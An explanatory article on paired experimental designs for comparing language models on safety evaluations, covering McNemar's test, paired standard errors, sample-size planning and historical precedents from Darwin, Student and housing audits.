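# Paired experimental designs for comparing AI systems on safety evaluations

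## Comparing AI systems on safety tests: items, scores and pairs

A paired experimental design compares two things by testing both on the same cases and measuring the difference within each case. In AI safety work, the two things are usually two language models, or one model under two conditions, and the cases are prompts. Researchers use these designs to find out, for example, whether a new model refuses dangerous requests more reliably than an old one, or whether a model treats a request differently when it is written in another language. The method predates computers and comes from agriculture and medicine.

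If an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests, and model A complies with 12 of them while model B complies with 8, is B safer?

The two models' compliance rates aren't enough to determine which is safer. The comparison depends on what counted as complying and where the requests came from, and it depends heavily on whether both models got the same requests.

### Items and scores

An item is one test case and its scoring rule, here a request and a rule that scores the reply 1 if the model complied in a harmful way and 0 if it didn't. The items test a system, meaning a model with its settings, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's words). Changing the system prompt creates a different system, which may well score differently.

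*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models handle risky prompts, sorts replies into three classes: refusal, where the model declines to engage; safe compliance, where it responds helpfully and without harm; and unsafe compliance, where it produces harmful, discriminatory or otherwise unsafe content. The harmful compliance rate counts only the unsafe class, so a model that complies harmfully 12% of the time does not necessarily refuse the other 88%. For example, it may answer a question about a poison with first-aid advice. The audit also measures over-refusal, the needless refusal of harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero but be useless. In the question about A and B, "safer" means only that B has a lower harmful compliance rate.

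Reading hundreds of replies per system is slow, so evaluators often leave the labelling to an automated grader, which is itself a language model. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how running a model more cheaply affects its safety, used the grader Llama Guard 3 to label replies to 472 harmful requests. To check for grader mistakes, two people who did not know which condition each reply came from labelled 587 of the replies, and they agreed with each other on 97.3% of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, had graders from a different model family re-score 5,000 responses to test whether its conclusions depended on the first grader. When two systems are compared, grading errors that affect both equally tend to cancel, but a grader that misreads one system's style could produce a gap of four percentage points where no real difference exists.

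### How far to trust a percentage

The evaluator uses those 100 requests to learn how the two models treat harmful requests in general, including ones that no one has written yet. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of possible items. A different draw would give a different percentage, even if the model stayed the same.

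*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. But with a new draw of 100 questions, the first model's score would typically change by about 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang notes that this source of error disappears if you care only about one fixed list of questions, such as the published questions of a driving test.

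It is somewhat generous to assume that the items in a safety test are drawn at random, because people write the harmful requests or collect them from earlier attacks. The statistics then describe the kinds of requests those people thought of.

The mean is the average. Model A's scores are twelve 1s and eighty-eight 0s, so its mean is 0.12. The variance measures how widely the scores scatter around the mean, and is the average of their squared distances from it. For yes-or-no scores, the variance equals the mean times one minus the mean, which for A is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.32 for A.

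The standard error is the amount by which the mean itself would typically move if the evaluator drew a fresh set of items. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. For A that is 0.32 divided by 10, or 3.2 percentage points, and for B it is 2.7. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above, and an interval built this way will contain the true value in roughly 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. (With so few harmful replies the recipe is only approximate.)

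| | Harmful compliance | Interval with 100 items | Interval with 1,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 12% | 5.6% to 18.4% | 10.0% to 14.0% |
| Model B | 8% | 2.7% to 13.3% | 6.3% to 9.7% |

The intervals overlap heavily with 100 items but no longer overlap with 1,000 items and the same percentages. Using ten times as many items makes them only about three times narrower. Published intervals are also narrower when they rest on more data. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports intervals about 1.5 to 4 points wide for averages over many languages, and much wider ones for English-only figures, which rest on at most 200 requests.

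The usual formulas for confidence intervals work poorly when scores are at or near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all 100 prompts, its scores have no variance and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its refusal rate. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measured refusals in English and Somali, had this problem twice and switched to the Wilson interval, which works better at these extremes and gave a range of 96% to 100%.

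Covariance and correlation describe how two sets of scores vary together. The covariance is the average, across items, of the difference between A's score and A's mean multiplied by the difference between B's score and B's mean. It is positive if the two models tend to comply with the same requests. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1.

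Suppose that all 8 requests B complied with are among A's 12. The correlation is then about 0.8, and the models disagree on only 4 requests, with B better on all of them. Now suppose the two lists share only one request. The correlation is then practically zero, and the models disagree on 18 requests, with B better on 11 and A better on 7, which looks much more like luck. Statisticians call an item discordant when the two halves of a pair get different yes-or-no scores on it. The percentages are 12 and 8 in both cases, so you can't work out the number of discordant items from them alone.

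### What counts as a pair

A paired design keeps the scores linked item by item, so that this information survives into the analysis. It comes in two forms.

In a same-item comparison, two systems answer identical items. *SafeStart* uses this design to test models built from many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which switch on for each piece of text. An operator can reduce computation by switching on even fewer. The study sent the same prompts to the original model and to a version with fewer active experts, then counted how many replies changed from safe to harmful and how many changed from harmful to safe.

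Keeping the items identical can take some care. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) examines how often a model gives in under pressure on requests that it refuses when asked plainly. Two versions of a model refuse different requests at first, so testing each version on its own refusals would mean using different items. A version that refused only the most blatant requests might then face an easier pressure test than the other. The paper's paired comparison therefore includes only those requests, out of 296, that both versions refused at first.

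In the other form, the prompt pair, one system gets two versions of an item that are meant to differ in a single feature. *SomaliBench Eval* gave each model the same 100 prompts in English and in Somali and subtracted the Somali refusal rate from the English one. A discordant item here is a prompt that the model refused in exactly one of the two languages. The condition, meaning what varies within each pair, is the language.

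The alternative is to use independent groups, where A gets one set of 100 requests and B gets another 100 from the same pool. Wang compares this to two students who sat different exams. One scored 50% this year and the other 60% last year, but last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point lead would be stronger evidence of a real difference if both had sat the same exam. Independent groups are still valid, and Miller points out that they let an outsider compare two models whose developers reported scores on different random subsets of a test. However, the comparisons are usually noisier.

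Paired designs have a similar name to "pairwise comparison", a different method in which a judge, human or machine, sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Chatbot Arena ranks models this way, turning many such votes into a rating for each model. In a paired design, each answer gets its own score, and one score is then subtracted from the other. The distinction matters for safety because a judge who has to choose between two sets of working bomb instructions will still pick a winner, even though both models have failed.

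### Maize, sleeping drugs and home seekers

Charles Darwin tested whether cross-fertilised plants grow taller than self-fertilised ones. His maize experiment had 15 pairs, and the two plants in each pair germinated at the same time and grew in the same pot. Fisher reanalyses the data in *The Design of Experiments* by taking the difference in height within each pair. The crossed plants were taller by about 2.6 inches on average, with a standard error of 1.2 inches, so the difference is just significant at the usual 5% level.

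Fisher concludes from this that conditions need to be alike only between the things being compared, so the pots themselves can differ by any amount. Likewise, a safety test can include both crude and devious requests as long as both systems get all of them. Grouping similar units into blocks and comparing treatments within each block is called blocking. A pair is a block of two. Fisher developed his methods at the Rothamsted agricultural station, where experimenters had small numbers of highly variable plants, animals and plots to work with, according to the University of Adelaide's *Rothamsted Experimental Station 1919-1933*.

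A classic medical example comes from Student's *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908), which analyzed data from ten patients who each received two sleeping drugs. The extra sleep had a standard deviation of 1.70 hours under one drug and 1.90 under the other, but the standard deviation of each patient's difference between the two drugs was only 1.17 hours. Student attributed this to correlation between the results, since a patient who responds well to one drug probably responds well to the other.

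Stephen Senn, in the James Lind Library's *Cushny and Peebles and optical isomers*, reports that Student copied the column labels wrongly and so misread which drugs the trial compared. Senn also notes a weakness in the trial itself. The doctors left no gap between treatments, so one night's drug might still have been acting the next night. An effect of the first presentation on the response to the second is called carryover.

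The prompt pair descends from the housing audit. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace the audit to American community groups of the 1950s, which sent pairs of testers to ask the same landlord or agent about the same kind of home. The first national study, in 1977, ran 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013), in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, report on a later round of more than 8,000 tests. One tester in each pair was white and the other was black, Hispanic or Asian. The two were of the same gender and similar age, presented themselves as equally qualified, and separately recorded what the agent told them. The demographic prompt swap uses the same design, but replaces the tester with a name or stated ethnicity in a prompt.

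Audits of this kind are very noisy. Somebody may rent the flat between the two visits, or the agent may be in a hurry during one of them. In a small trial in two cities, researchers added a third tester of the same race as one of the original two. The two same-race testers often got different treatment too, and the results suggested that most, if not all, of the cases that favoured the minority tester were random.

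### Asking again as if for the first time

Language models suit paired designs better than patients or letting agents do. A model's internal parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, and a model without memory starts every new conversation from the same state, with only the text it is given. An evaluator can therefore send a request in English and then, in a new conversation, in Somali, without the first affecting the second. Wang writes that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, and that doctors cannot undo a treatment and try again. The evaluator can also change one part of a prompt and keep every other word the same, whereas two human testers always differ in other ways.

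Even from a fresh start, a model may reply differently to the same prompt, because models normally choose their words partly at random. *SafeStart* removed that randomness by always taking the most probable next word or word fragment, then ran the original models four more times with the prompts in a different order. The same model's share of harmful replies still moved by up to 2.75 percentage points, because the hardware does not reproduce its calculations exactly. For comparison, the gap between A and B was only 4 points. Independence also fails if the product keeps notes on its users, or if the evaluator puts both versions of a prompt into one conversation.

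These comparisons rest on two assumptions about the items. The first is that the systems have not seen them before, either in training or by looking them up. Prior exposure (contamination) can change a score without changing the behaviour the score is supposed to measure. If B's developer trained it to refuse these exact requests, its score of 8% is weak evidence of how it would respond to the next hundred. The second assumption is that using an item doesn't change it. This holds for a typed question, however many models have answered it, but not for a task in which a model messages a real person. That person has already received a message by the time the second model takes its turn, so the two models don't take the same test.

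## Why giving two systems the same items makes the comparison more precise

Suppose the evaluator now sends the same 300 harmful prompts to A and B, collects one answer to each prompt from each system, and sorts the prompts by which systems complied.

| | B complied | B did not comply | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A complied | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| A did not comply | 4 | 260 | 264 |
| Total | 24 | 276 | 300 |

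A complied with 12% of the prompts and B with 8%, as before. The 95% interval runs from 8.3% to 15.7% for A and from 4.9% to 11.1% for B. The test may still be able to distinguish the systems even though these intervals overlap.

*w2d error bars*, a set of university teaching notes on machine learning, describes it as a common mistake to conclude from overlapping error bars that two models can't be told apart. In the notes' example, one model beats another by 0.1 on each of 1,000 test cases, while the standard error of each model's average is 0.5. The error bars overlap almost completely, yet there is hardly any doubt about which model is better. The bars are wide because the cases vary so much, but both models faced the same cases, so this variation does not affect the difference between their scores.

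### The variance of a difference

If a and b are the scores of systems A and B on one prompt, and d is a minus b, then d is 1 if only A complied, −1 if only B complied, and 0 if both or neither did. The average of d over all 300 prompts is (16 − 4)/300, or 4 percentage points, which is also the difference between the two compliance rates.

To find the variance of d, take its distance from its average on one prompt. That distance is a's distance from A's mean, minus b's distance from B's mean. Squaring it gives three terms: the square of a's distance, plus the square of b's distance, minus twice the product of the two. Now average each term over all the prompts. The first becomes the variance of A's scores, the second becomes the variance of B's scores, and the product becomes their covariance:

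Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Dividing the variance of the per-prompt difference by the number of prompts, n, gives the variance of the average difference, and the square root of that is its standard error. If A and B had received separate random sets of prompts, their scores would be uncorrelated and the covariance term would be zero, so the benefit of pairing comes entirely from that term.

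In the example, the variances are 0.1056 for A and 0.0736 for B, which add up to 0.1792. If the two systems' failures were unrelated, both would comply on about 3 of the 300 prompts (12% of 8%). They actually both complied on 20. The covariance is the observed share minus the expected share, 20/300 − 0.12 × 0.08, or 0.057. Subtracting it twice from the sum leaves a variance of 0.065 for the difference between the systems on each prompt.

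| | Separate sets of 300 prompts | The same 300 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the difference on one prompt | 0.179 | 0.065 |
| Standard error of the 4-point gap | 2.44 points | 1.47 points |
| Gap divided by standard error (z) | 1.64 | 2.72 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.8 to 8.8 points | 1.1 to 6.9 points |

By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The same difference in compliance rates is therefore significant with shared prompts but not with separate ones. To get a standard error of 1.47 points with separate prompts, the evaluator would need about 2.75 times as many prompts per system, or roughly 826 for A and another 826 for B.

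If the two systems' scores have the same variance, σ², their covariance is ρσ², where ρ (rho) is the correlation. The variance of the average difference is then 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n with shared items and 2σ²/n with separate ones. Pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. In the example, ρ is about 0.65, which gives a reduction of about 65%. The exact figure is 64% because the two systems' variances differ slightly.

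Miller recommends computing the paired standard error directly from the item-by-item differences, by taking their standard deviation and dividing by the square root of n. The same quantity also follows from three numbers that a developer could publish, the two separate standard errors and the correlation:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B)

This is one reason Miller wants developers to report correlations alongside scores. Without ρ or the individual results, a reader with two published percentages can only use the unpaired formula, even if both systems answered identical prompts.

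Pairing of this kind changes only the uncertainty of the estimate, and the gap is 4 points under either analysis. *Better than Average* (2021) also uses pairing to rank the systems. It re-evaluated 296 comparisons of language-processing systems by how often one system beats another on the same test case, instead of by the usual average scores. The choice of method changed which systems came out best in about 30% of the comparisons. With two systems and yes-or-no scores, the methods always agree, because the system that wins more of the discordant items also has the better average. They can disagree when scores are graded, since one system may win narrowly on most items and lose badly on a few.

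Giving the systems separate sets of prompts can also bias the comparison unless the prompts are assigned at random, and adding prompts won't remove that bias. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rules out a direct comparison of models on its main collection of 1,250 prompts and replies because the prompts were not matched across models. For a second dataset, six models answered the same 600 prompts.

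### Why the correlation is usually positive

Some requests are so blatant that nearly every system refuses them, and others are disguised well enough that several systems comply. This difference in expected score from item to item is called item variation. When the same items are hard for both systems, their scores rise and fall together, and subtracting one score from the other removes the variation they share.

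Subtraction doesn't remove answer variation, the differences between one system's repeated answers to the same item. If A and B each comply with a prompt half the time, at random, their results will differ in half of all trials, although neither is safer. The scores of two copies of the same model can therefore have a correlation well below 1 when each copy answers each item only once. Averaging the scores of several answers per item reduces this noise.

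*A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper by its publisher, the AI company Anthropic, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. By the shortcut above, pairing would remove 30% to 70% of the variance, and an unpaired study would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many items per system for the same precision. The post calls this gain "free", which is fair if both systems were going to answer the whole test anyway. But these tests mostly measure knowledge and skill. Two models may both fail a hard algebra problem for the same reason, and it isn't obvious that their refusals would overlap in the same way.

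There is some evidence that models tend to fail on the same prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models produced 41,944 replies, about 6,000 each, of which 1,535 (3.7%) were harmful. All seven models failed on 18 of the prompts. If each model failed independently on about 3.7% of prompts, the chance of finding even one such prompt would be less than one in a million.

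Models from the same family share even more failures. All three models from Google's Gemma family failed on 43 prompts that no model from another family failed. The Gemma models averaged a harmful response rate of 5.55%, so if their failures were independent, all three would have failed together on about one prompt. They failed together on at least 61, counting the 18 prompts that every model failed. If every model answered every prompt, those 61 imply an average correlation of at least 0.14 between two Gemma models. The real figure is probably higher, because this rough calculation leaves out prompts on which exactly two of them failed.

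Closely related models do not always fail on the same items. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how closely models' failures match, prompt by prompt (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safety training). Failures were more closely correlated between the models it calls twins than between other pairs built to the same recipe but, as the title indicates, identical training did not give the twins identical weaknesses. An evaluator who compares a new model with its predecessor can reasonably expect a positive correlation, but should measure it before relying on a particular value.

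### When pairing gains nothing, or loses

The correlation can be zero or negative. This could happen if A's developer concentrated on requests about weapons and neglected fraud, while B's developer did the opposite. On a test with many requests of both kinds, each system would fail where the other is strong. The next table shows three possible results for 100 prompts. In every row, A complies with 50 and B with 40, so the gap is 10 points, and the standard error would be 7.0 points if the systems were given separate prompts.

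| Both complied | Only A | Only B | Neither | ρ | Paired standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 0.61 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 7.0 points |
| 5 | 45 | 35 | 15 | −0.61 | 8.9 points |

When ρ is zero, sharing the prompts adds no precision, though the study needs only 100 prompts, where separate sets would need 200. When ρ is −0.61, sharing makes the comparison noisier, because a new sample of prompts that happened to include more fraud would hurt A and help B, so the gap between them would vary more than with separate sets.

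The paired formula is correct whenever both systems receive the same prompts, whatever the sign of ρ. When the correlation is negative, the unpaired formula, which assumes separate prompts, understates the uncertainty. Here it would give 7.0 points when the true uncertainty is 8.9.

This risk is small for most safety tests because failures are rare. If system A complies with 12% of prompts and system B with 8%, ρ would be only −0.11 even if they never complied with the same prompt. Pairing would then raise the variance by 11%. In the best case, where A complies with every prompt that B does, pairing cuts the variance by 79%.

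The maximum possible correlation also falls as the two compliance rates move apart. If A complies with 12% of prompts and B with only 1%, ρ can't exceed 0.27, because most of A's failures have no counterpart in B. Pairing then removes at most about 15% of the variance. This rarely matters, because an 11-point gap is easy to detect anyway. Pairing helps most when two systems behave nearly alike, as is usual when a developer wants to know if an update made a model slightly worse.

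### McNemar's test

The standard paired test for yes-or-no scores is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the discordant items. The running example has 20 of these, 16 on which only A complied and 4 on which only B did.

If the two systems were equally prone to comply, each discordant prompt would be like the toss of a fair coin, as likely to count against A as against B. The evaluator would expect about 10 each way. McNemar's statistic is the square of the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

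(16 − 4)² / (16 + 4) = 144 / 20 = 7.2

When there is no real difference, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 7.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the systems were equally prone to comply.

The exact version of the test calculates the p-value directly from the coin-toss probabilities. Twenty tosses can come out in 1,048,576 ways, and 6,196 of those contain 16 or more heads. Doubling that share, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.012. The result is still significant, but the exact p-value is more than 1.5 times the approximate one. The exact test is the safer choice when there are few discordant items.

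It may seem wasteful to throw away 280 of the 300 prompts. But the 260 prompts that neither system complied with contain no evidence about which one complies more, and neither do the 20 that both complied with. (Those 20 may be the most alarming prompts in the set. They just don't distinguish A from B.)

The other 280 prompts do affect the size of the gap. If the evaluator adds 2,000 crude requests that both systems refuse, McNemar's statistic stays at 7.2 and the p-value doesn't change, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to about half a point. A report that gave only the p-value would hide this, so the evaluator should publish the gap and its interval too. *SafeStart* reports an exact McNemar test on the replies that flipped between safe and harmful, along with a 95% interval for the change, calculated with a method designed for paired yes-or-no data.

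A high p-value doesn't show that two systems are equally safe, since a small test will produce one whether or not they are. *SafeStart* instead calls a change equivalent to zero only when the whole 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero. Pairing makes this standard easier to meet. Suppose the original model and the cheaper version each received a different set of 472 requests and complied with 12% of them. The ordinary formula would give an interval extending about 3.5 points either side of the measured change, so even a change of exactly zero would fail. If both received the same requests, a measured change of zero would pass as long as fewer than about 75 replies flipped.

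The test also depends on how the evaluator scores unusual replies. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of whether commercial models lead users to scam websites, used McNemar's test to compare pairs of models on the same prompts. Some prompts triggered the models' content filters, so the study ran one analysis that took the filters into account and another that kept only the 637 of 1,377 prompts that every model completed. Both analyses are properly paired, but an operator who will run the model with its filter needs the first. The second is more informative about the models themselves, though probably on a milder set of prompts.

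McNemar's test also works for two versions of a prompt given to one system. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reworded 370 harmful requests without changing their meaning and tested five models. Of 20 McNemar tests, 6 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and in most of those 6, rewording made the model safer. The other 14 don't prove that wording had no effect, because the test detects only a net change. If rewording turned 30 safe replies harmful and 30 harmful replies safe, the statistic would be zero.

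### When failures are rare

With few discordant items, the exact test can't reach significance however one-sided they are. If all five discordant prompts count against A, the p-value is the chance of five heads or five tails in five tosses, or 2/32, which is 0.0625. With six it is 2/64, or 0.031. No two-sided exact test can therefore give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant items. (A one-sided test needs five, but the evaluator has to decide before seeing the data which system might be worse.)

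| Discordant items | Least lopsided split with p below 0.05 | Two-sided exact p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | none | 0.063 at best |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 |

This limit is a serious problem for safety tests of well-behaved systems. Suppose A complies with one harmful prompt in 1,000 and B never complies. That difference could matter a lot for a product with millions of users. But a test with 1,000 prompts would produce about one discordant item, and the evaluator would need about 7,900 prompts for an 80% chance of finding at least six. Pairing does not solve this problem, because it removes variation between items but does not increase the number of failures.

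The ordinary formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this is fine for tests with thousands of items but performs very poorly on small, specialised ones, where it usually makes results look far more certain than they are. Even a few hundred prompts may be too few for a paired yes-or-no comparison, because the approximation depends on the number of discordant items. In the running example, which has 300 prompts, the z of 2.72 corresponds to a p-value of 0.007, while the exact test gives 0.012.

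An evaluator who can't run thousands of prompts can choose more devious ones, so that both systems fail more often and produce more discordant items. But the result then applies to devious prompts and may not hold in ordinary use, where the two systems might differ less or even rank in the opposite order.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for planning the size of a test in advance:

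n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

Here n is the number of items and δ is the smallest gap the evaluator wants to detect. The two z values depend on the error risks the evaluator accepts. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists (α) and a 20% risk of missing a gap of size δ (β), and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

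The middle bracket holds the variance. In it, ω² is the item variation left after pairing, which equals Var(x<sub>A</sub>) + Var(x<sub>B</sub>) − 2 Cov(x<sub>A</sub>, x<sub>B</sub>), where x is a system's average score on an item over endless repeats. The σ² terms are the two systems' answer variation, and K is the number of answers each system gives per item. When each system gives one answer per item, the bracket equals the variance of the observed differences, which is 0.065 in the running example.

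To detect a gap of 4 points, the evaluator therefore needs 7.85 × 0.065/0.04², or about 320 shared prompts. With separate prompts, the variance is 0.179 and each system needs about 880. If the true gap is 4 points, a paired study with 300 prompts would detect it about 78% of the time, and an unpaired study with 300 prompts per system about 37% of the time. An evaluator who has only 300 prompts in total and splits them between the systems would detect the gap even less often, since each system would get only 150.

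Because δ is squared, detecting a gap half as large requires about four times as many prompts. At the running example's rate of disagreement, the 472 prompts in *SafeStart* could reliably reveal a gap as small as about 3.3 points, while 100 prompts could reveal one only as small as about 7 points. The formula also assumes that the prompts are unrelated, so ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten prompts.

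Miller's worked example contains an arithmetic slip. In it, two systems each have a variance of 1/12, for a total of 1/6. Miller states that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the difference by a third, to 1/9, but the paper's formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, which is half the original variance.

The same error affects the planning example. To detect a gap of 3 points, Miller puts 1/9 into the formula and gets 969 items, but the correct value of 1/12 gives 727. As of February 2026, the paper's public record listed only the original version of 1 November 2024, which prints 1/9 and 969. Anyone who follows the example will therefore collect more items than necessary. Miller's advice that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions rests partly on the higher number and partly on invented values for the variances, as the paper acknowledges. An evaluator with results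 from an earlier test can do better by using the actual rate of disagreement in those results.

### Gains measured in practice

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of creative tasks, compared 58 language models using each model's scores on the same 80 items. It tested all 1,653 pairs of models for a difference in imagination, once with a paired test and once with an unpaired test on the same scores. After correcting for the number of tests, the paired analysis found a significant difference in 54 pairs, while the unpaired analysis found none.

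Giving two systems the same items makes the comparison more precise because most of the variation in scores came from differences between items. These accounted for 74.5% of the variation, while differences between the models accounted for only 0.41%. An earlier version of the dataset could not have supported this analysis because 89% of its items had been answered by only one model.

The count of zero somewhat exaggerates the disadvantage of an unpaired study, because Tang and colleagues analysed shared items as if they were separate. With shared items, the measured gap between two similar models stays small, and the unpaired test compares that gap with a large standard error. In a study with separate items, the gaps would have varied more, and some pairs would probably have reached significance, a number of them by chance. The paired analysis also left 97% of the model pairs unresolved.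 Eighty items are few, and some of these models may hardly differ.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured the gain in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using six sets of machine translations that people had scored for quality. Each set had between 1,098 and 1,955 source texts, and every system translated all of them. For each pair of systems, they calculated how much larger the variance would be if the systems had translated separate texts. The last column below converts their averages into a rough correlation, assuming the two systems' variances are equal.

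| Translation task | Average rise in variance without pairing | Implied ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to German, 2022 | 128% | 0.56 |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 181% | 0.64 |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 128% | 0.56 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 16% | 0.14 |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 18% | 0.15 |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 56% | 0.36 |

The paper prints the first figure as 1.28, which is the increase as a share of the paired variance, so the variance more than doubles without pairing. Pairing helped for at least 98% of the system pairs in every set, but the size of the gain varied more than tenfold. This may be partly because the raters in 2022 used a different scoring method from those in 2023 and 2024. Noise in the scoring lowers the correlation, as randomness in the answers does.

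Gao and colleagues also combined a small number of human scores with automatic scores for many more texts. Pairing still helped in most cases, but by less. For Czech to Ukrainian, going without pairing raised the variance by 33% instead of 56%. The automatic scores usually predicted how people would rate one translation better than they predicted the difference between two translations of the same text. Safety evaluators who combine human labels with an automated grader could similarly lose part of the gain from pairing.

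Neither of these studies is a safety test, and published safety evaluations that analyse the same scores both with and without pairing are hard to find. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an unpaired analysis may fail to distinguish models even when their scores differ widely. It scored 20 models in ten areas of safety, and their average shares of safe responses ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but a standard test for comparing many averages found no significant difference between any two models.

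The scores varied widely between areas, with standard deviations of 30 points for Command R and 21 for Claude Haiku 3.5. Much of that variation was common to the models. In privacy and impersonation, for example, each of the six best models gave safe responses less than half of the time. The study's test treats these differences between areas as noise. Comparing the models within each area would subtract the shared part, although ten areas are few for separating 190 pairs of models. Comparing them prompt by prompt would yield far more paired scores, if all 20 models answered the same prompts and the individual scores are available.

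## Repeated answers, related items and more than two systems

If the evaluator puts the same 300 prompts to A and B a second time, the 4-point gap will probably come out slightly different, because pairing does not remove answer variation. The law of total variance splits the variance of the paired difference into a part that comes from the prompts and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers:

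Var(A − B) = Var(x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub>) + σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²

As before, x is a system's average score on an item over endless repeats, and σ² is the system's answer variation, averaged over all items. The first term is the item variation left after pairing. It is zero if the expected gap between the systems is the same on every item, and large if A is much worse on some items and B is much worse on others.

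Pairing removes the item variation that the two systems share, but their answer variations add up because A's random word choices are independent of B's. Averaging K answers per prompt from each system divides answer variation by K and leaves item variation unchanged.

### More answers or more items

In the 300-prompt example, the variance of the difference was 0.065. One answer per prompt isn't enough to separate this into answer variation and item variation, so the next table shows results for two possible splits. In the first, answer variation accounts for 0.050 and item variation for 0.015. In the second, answer variation accounts for 0.010 and item variation for 0.055. The table entries are standard errors of the gap, in percentage points.

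| Prompts | Answers per prompt from each system | Mostly answer variation | Mostly item variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.82 | 1.37 |
| 300 | no limit | 0.71 | 1.35 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Collecting ten answers per prompt cuts the standard error by almost half in the first case and barely changes it in the second. Adding new prompts reduces it in both. If prompts cost nothing, an evaluator with a fixed number of answers to collect should always use as many prompts as possible, with one answer per prompt.

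Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce or expensive, as they often are in safety work, where an expert may have to write and check each one. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as getting one answer to it from each system, the best K is the square root of c times the ratio of answer variation to item variation. If c is 30, the best K is ten answers per prompt in the first case and two in the second.

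Collecting more answers per item is also the only way to reduce the variance when the evaluator cares about one fixed list of items and has already used them all. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of automated graders, derives the variance for a test of N items from which the evaluator samples M. Its formula multiplies the variance due to items by 1 − M/N, which is zero when M equals N.

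An evaluator who collects repeated answers should average them within each prompt before computing the standard error. With ten answers to each of 300 prompts, averaging gives 300 data points. Miller points out that treating the answers as 3,000 independent data points gives the wrong standard error.

### How much refusals vary

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next word or word fragment. An automated grader labelled each reply as refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the prompts got different labels across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature zero, the figure was still 5% to 12%.

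Some of these changes came from the grader. For one model, 154 prompts each produced five identical replies at temperature zero, but the grader gave mixed labels to the replies for 9 of those prompts.

The instability varied widely across prompts. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, got the same label in all 20 runs on 68% of the prompts, while requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Collecting ten answers to every prompt would be wasteful when most prompts always produce a refusal. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, proposes Neyman allocation: ask each question a few times, estimate the standard deviation of its answers, and divide the remaining runs among the questions in proportion to those standard deviations.

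The rule can miss rare failures in safety tests. If a system complies with a prompt 5% of the time, all three trial answers will be refusals in 86% of cases. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the rule allocates no more answers to that prompt. A minimum number of further answers for every prompt would reduce this risk.

### Wang's comparison of all pairs

Wang measured both kinds of variation on a much larger scale, with more than 100,000 pairs of models. The method computes the variance of the paired difference for every pair of models that answered the same test, and splits it into its two parts wherever there are several answers per question. It then plots the standard errors against accuracy, leaving out pairs in which one model is clearly better.

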